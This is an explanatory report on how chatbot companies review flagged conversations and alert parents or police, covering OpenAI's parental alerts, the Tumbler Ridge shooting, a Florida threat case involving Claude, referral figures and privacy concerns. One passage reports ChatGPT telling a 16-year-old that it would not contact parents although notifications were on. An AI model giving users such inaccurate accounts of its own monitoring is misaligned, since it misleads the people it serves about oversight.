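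Other provisions may do more to improve the evidence. If a company learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent as soon as practicable, if it hasn't already. It must also keep the relevant conversation records for at least three years. Companies with revenue of at least $500 million also need an independent child safety audit by January 2029 and must publish a summary. An auditor could measure response times from the company's internal records, but the law doesn't explicitly require this.

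### Early warning, false alarms and privacy

When OpenAI launched the alerts to parents, it acknowledged that some would be false and said it was better to alert a parent than to stay silent. It is more cautious about sending alerts for violence. A July 2026 update to *家長控制簡介* (2025), the Chinese edition of the launch announcement, describes alerts about accounts banned for violent activity as deliberately narrow and not intended to cover fiction, gaming or general anger.

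Human review can remove many false alarms, but some will still reach parents. In the earlier hypothetical example, 8% of the detector's alerts are real, and the reviewer removes 90% of false alarms but wrongly dismisses 10% of real cases. About 44% of the messages that reach parents would then be about real danger. A parent might accept those odds, since a false alarm may mean one frightening evening and an awkward conversation. It can harm the teenager more, especially if the chat also touched on something the parent didn't know, or if the teenager stops telling anyone about suicidal thoughts.

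The institute's tests measured missing alerts but not false ones, so they can't show whether OpenAI should send more alerts. The institute says some mental health apps designed for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure. This shows a fast response is possible, at least for a smaller service, but the institute doesn't say how often those apps phone parents needlessly.

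Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth well-being, told Platformer (*ChatGPT adds parental controls*) that the aim is to give parents enough information to act while preserving some privacy for teenagers. The alerts in the tests did not give parents enough information, because a parent couldn't tell whether the conversation had happened ten minutes or three days earlier. Adding the time would reveal almost nothing private, and adding whether the teenager had mentioned a plan would reveal far less than a transcript. Vaishnavi J (2025) argues more generally, in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, that many design choices can protect both safety and privacy.

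Teenagers also need to know that an alert is possible. In the September screenshot from the 16-year-old's account, ChatGPT told the user that it wouldn't contact parents, although parental notifications were on. A teenager who believed this and whose parent then got an alert would have good reason not to confide in the chatbot again. Adam's Law will require companies to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may hear about signs of danger. The warning is fairer to teenagers, but it may lead some to say less or to unlink their accounts. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) reported at the launch that teenagers can unlink at any time, though OpenAI tells the parent when they do.

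Many teenagers will never be covered by alerts to parents. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues that parental controls fail to help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. If one teenager in five had a linked account, even a perfect alert system would miss any crisis among the other four. Other teenagers will register as adults. The testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version, even after the testers wrote that they were 13.

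Adults can choose whom OpenAI alerts, but a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time. If teenagers could also name another adult, such as an aunt or an older sibling, a reviewer would have someone else to alert when the parent is the source of the danger. Some teenagers might also be more willing to keep the alerts on.

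## Records of flagged chatbot conversations that human reviewers judged

OpenAI's alerts to families mostly concern users who may harm themselves. When a user seems likely to attack somebody else, a company's staff must decide whether to tell the police. A few of these decisions have become public through lawsuits, arrest reports and leaks.

Such records can show where a process stopped: whether the software raised an alert, whether a person read the conversation, what that person recommended and who made the final decision. They can't show how often the process works, because cases mostly become public when they end in violence or an arrest. People outside the company don't hear about it when a reviewer correctly dismisses an alert about a violent short story, or when a reviewer dismisses a real threat and the user then has a change of heart.

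### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and a member of staff at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counted 27 wounded.

According to OpenAI's brief account, which Depner (2026) reported a month later, the company banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 over problematic interactions and did not tell the police, and she got round the ban with a second account. Most other details come from lawsuits and from Wall Street Journal reporting on arguments inside the company. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes the lawsuits, and *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* (Dupré) summarises the Journal's findings.

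| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI's software flags the account | OpenAI accepts this; the label "gun violence activity and planning" comes from a lawsuit |
| June 2025 | Reviewers read the conversations, and several urge leaders to alert the authorities | Press reports and lawsuits |
| June 2025 | OpenAI bans the account and does not tell the police | OpenAI confirms both |
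| After the ban | The user continues on a second account | OpenAI confirms this, and says it learned of the account only after the attack |
| 10 February 2026 | The attack | Police and provincial government |
| April 2026 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologises by letter; victims' families file seven lawsuits | Apology public; claims unproven |
| 2 September 2026 | People who were at the school file 30 more lawsuits | Claims unproven |
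| 21 September 2026 | British Columbia sues OpenAI and Altman | Claims unproven |

A faster review would not have changed the outcome. The attack came more than seven months after OpenAI banned the account, so the company could have spent all summer deciding and still have warned the police in time. The reviewers didn't know how long they had, but they had read the conversations, and the company had closed the account because of them.

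### Who decides, and by what rule

According to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026), OpenAI did not alert the police because the conversations did not meet its threshold for a referral. Gizmodo described the company's standard as it stood earlier, when a reviewer who found an imminent threat to others could report the user. An attack seven months away would hardly count as imminent, so a reviewer could have applied that rule correctly and still missed the danger.

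Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays the Journal's reporting, describes a meeting in summer 2025 at which OpenAI staff went through about ten cases to decide when to contact the police. Investigators wanted to report far more than the 15 to 30 cases a year that the company typically referred. The legal team, reportedly echoing Altman, wanted more privacy for users. OpenAI argued that over-enforcement also causes harm, such as distressing a young person and their family when police turn up unannounced.

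The plaintiffs in the September lawsuits allege instead that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the public relations team overruled them. One complaint makes part of this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiff believes but can't yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the head of that team had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role. In his statement as Bond quotes it, he doesn't say who made the decision.

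If the plaintiffs are right, the investigators had enough time, information and competence but lacked the authority to act on their judgement, so their review was not meaningful in the sense used here. The remedy would be to let them contact the police themselves. If OpenAI is right, the main fault was in the threshold, and giving the investigators more authority under the same threshold might not have changed the result.

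Since the attack, OpenAI has changed how it describes the threshold. Its post *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, still requires an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, but describes the criteria as flexible because a user may never state the target, means and timing of an attack. Mint reports that OpenAI says it would refer the Tumbler Ridge account today. "Imminent" must therefore cover some cases with no known date. Dupré points out that the post doesn't mention Tumbler Ridge, although it appeared the day before the families' lawsuits became public, when reporters were already asking about them.

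The post also describes a process in which software flags an account, trained staff assess it in context, and a smaller number of cases go to a more detailed investigation. Each stage removes false alarms but can also miss a real threat. If the software, a first reviewer, an investigator and an executive each passed on 90% of the real threats that reached them, the police would hear about only 66% of all real threats.

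The ban may have made matters worse. It closed the account that worried reviewers, and OpenAI says it didn't know about the replacement account. A company that bans a user and tells nobody loses its best way to monitor that person and does nothing to reduce the danger.

British Columbia filed its lawsuit in the US district court in San Francisco. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* lists the claims as negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and liability for a defective product. The province and the local school district want compensation, including the cost of a new school, and a court order to prevent a repeat. The province asserts that one call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. That is plausible, since the attacker took two guns from her home (The New York Times, 2026) and a police visit might have led to their removal. But whether a visit would have done so depends on whether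 the guns were there in June and what officers could lawfully have done about them.

### A diary entry in Florida

In a Florida case that became widely known in October 2026, Anthropic's reviewers went to the police. The arrest report quotes two messages to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in which a woman allegedly wrote first that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office and then that she had got a new gun. International Business Times UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026) gives the times as 05:10 on 26 September and 01:07 the next day.

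*'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) cites investigators who say Anthropic's software looks for key phrases and threatening content. A woman's statements were severe enough to go to a human review team, which reported them. TechSpot adds that the reviewer considered the threat credible. Deputies detained the woman at home without incident, and the sheriff says she later explained that she uses AI like a diary. She faces an unproven felony charge.

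The exact delay is not public, and the hours at which the reviewer read the messages and the deputies arrived are unknown. A local news station reported the arrest on 30 September, so deputies reached her less than five days after the first message and less than four after the second. A response within days can be quick enough for a threat with no date, but it would come too late if the user meant to act that morning.

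If the reviewer saw both messages, the second made the case much stronger by adding a weapon to the target in the first. But it came almost 20 hours later, which is a long time to wait for more evidence if an attack is close.

The reviewer also couldn't ask the woman what she meant. She gave her explanation after deputies had been to her home, and it leaves her intent largely unclear, because people can use a diary to vent or to plan.

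It is also unclear how well the law applies to what people write to a chatbot. Florida's statute covers threats that a person sends or posts "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person", as McArthur (2022) quotes it. A prosecutor could argue that users should expect that a person may read what they write, because Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure to the police. A defence lawyer could answer that someone writing a diary isn't addressing anyone, and that a person read the entry only because of the company's alert.

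### Knowing how it ended

The Texas case in Mint's account is a useful check on hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once its outcome is known. A teenager spent hours getting ChatGPT to role-play a shooting at his school. He uploaded pictures of himself with a gun, a map of the school and photos of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, and the employees who described the case know of no violence by him since.

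From what is public, the Texan's conversations seem at least as alarming as those of the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Someone who had read both in 2025 and could report only one user might well have picked the Texan. That weakens the idea that the attacker stood out, but it doesn't excuse OpenAI's decision not to report the attacker, since it could have reported both.

To judge the reviewers fairly, experienced threat assessors would have to read many flagged conversations without knowing what the users did later. Attacks are too rare for this to measure accuracy well, but it would show how often experts agree and whether most of them would have called the police in June. Only the companies have the conversations, and Narcity reports that OpenAI refused to disclose the Tumbler Ridge conversations to the provincial government.

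It is also hard to judge whether a report to the police was warranted. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* describes an August case in which a Claude user threatened Anthropic's chief executive and wrote that he had bought a rifle. Anthropic told the police, who neither arrested nor charged him. He may never have been dangerous, or police attention may have deterred him.

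OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI over a March message about killing his ex-girlfriend. In August he pleaded guilty to charges that included written threats to kill. Making the threat is itself the offence, so even his guilty plea doesn't show that he would have carried it out.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI said in a company post that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The post gives no earlier figure for comparison. If the Journal's estimate of 15 to 30 a year is right and covers the same kind of referral, OpenAI now refers cases at roughly 27 to 53 times the old rate.

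A lower threshold could explain most of that increase, but so could better detection, more users or more threats. The total also doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose 20 of the 200 people would have attacked someone. OpenAI then caught 80% of such users if ChatGPT had 25 of them that quarter, and 10% if it had 200. In both cases, police looked into 180 people who would not have attacked anyone.

To interpret the total, outsiders would need to know how many alerts reviewers read, how many they dismissed, what the police found, and how long each referral took. A service that takes an hour to make each referral is very different from one that takes a fortnight, even if both make two hundred.

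OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and cites two news stories. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man was detained for 54 days, until 13 August, so his detention must have begun around 20 June. That means the referral was made in the second quarter and can't be one of the 200. His lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators couldn't tell whether the chatbot had discouraged him, played along or suggested the next step.

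The companies' regular transparency reports count requests from the authorities but leave out reports that a company makes voluntarily. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for the first half of 2026. Anthropic's report for the second half of 2025 lists none, according to Tom's Hardware.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing particular figures, so the report could omit the number of alerts, the outcomes and the delays.

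### Sending help to an unknown address

All these referrals went to police or federal agents who had time to find the user. A former dispatcher explains in Police1, a news site for police officers, why it is difficult in the United States for a chatbot or a reviewer to call an ambulance for a user who may die within the hour.

- A chat service often has no reliable address. The user may be on hotel Wi-Fi, on a borrowed phone or behind a virtual private network, which hides where a connection comes from.
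- Each 911 centre serves its own area, so a company that doesn't know the user's location can't tell which centre to call.
- The dispatcher needs someone to ring back. An account may have only a throwaway email address behind it.
- Software can mistake song lyrics or dark humour for a suicide note. People already misuse 911 for swatting, in which a hoaxer gets armed police sent to someone else's home, and a chatbot that called 911 could give them another way to do it.

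A relative whom the user has named in advance avoids the first two problems, because the relative probably knows where the user lives.

The dispatcher suggests four options. Users could store a verified address and phone number in a safety profile and agree to share them in a crisis. The chatbot could offer buttons for 911 and a crisis line, and remind the user to confirm their address. It could connect the user to a crisis counsellor, who would see a summary and decide whether to call 911. Or 911 centres could accept a standard data message from chat companies, containing the time, the location and a confidence score, and let supervisors decide what to do with it.

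The counsellor seems the most promising, because the counsellor joins the conversation as an operator and can ask where the user is and whether they have already taken something. But the user has to accept the offer. The profile and the buttons also need the user's cooperation, and someone planning to shoot others won't volunteer an address. The data message works without cooperation if the company has the user's location, but that is the information it most often lacks.

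### The case against reporting more

Tumbler Ridge has increased the pressure on AI companies to report. Tim Marple, who once worked on OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that such cases show the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wants Canada's Criminal Code changed so that AI companies can be held criminally liable.

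One civil-liberties objection is that chat companies use software to scan everyone's conversations, including those of people who have done nothing to attract suspicion. Police usually need legal authority to read a private diary, but chat companies can volunteer what they find, so these people depend on a reviewer's judgement to keep their words private. People who fear a visit from the police may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including those who were trying to talk themselves out of them.

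Suppose reviewers read 1,000 alerts about violence, and only one concerns a future attacker. If they report that user and 5% of the others, the police receive 51 names, 50 of which belong to people who were not going to attack anyone. A good chance of preventing a school shooting would seem to justify a short doorstep conversation with each of those 50 people, but arresting them would be much harder to defend.

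McArthur found that the threat statute had led to the arrest of at least two dozen children in Lee County between the start of 2020 and late 2022. *'Shoddy' police work led to arrest of autistic child* (Levy, 2021) describes an earlier case there, in which a 12-year-old with autism spent a night in jail over a threatening email from his account. His family and lawyer say he didn't commit the crime. A chat company has the same difficulty knowing who was typing.

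Reviewers therefore can't set a sensible threshold for reporting by looking only at the conversation, because the harm of a false report depends on what the police do with it. A company could require stronger evidence where officers tend to arrest people before investigating. But then two users who typed the same sentence would be treated differently depending on their county, and people living near the more dangerous user might get no warning.
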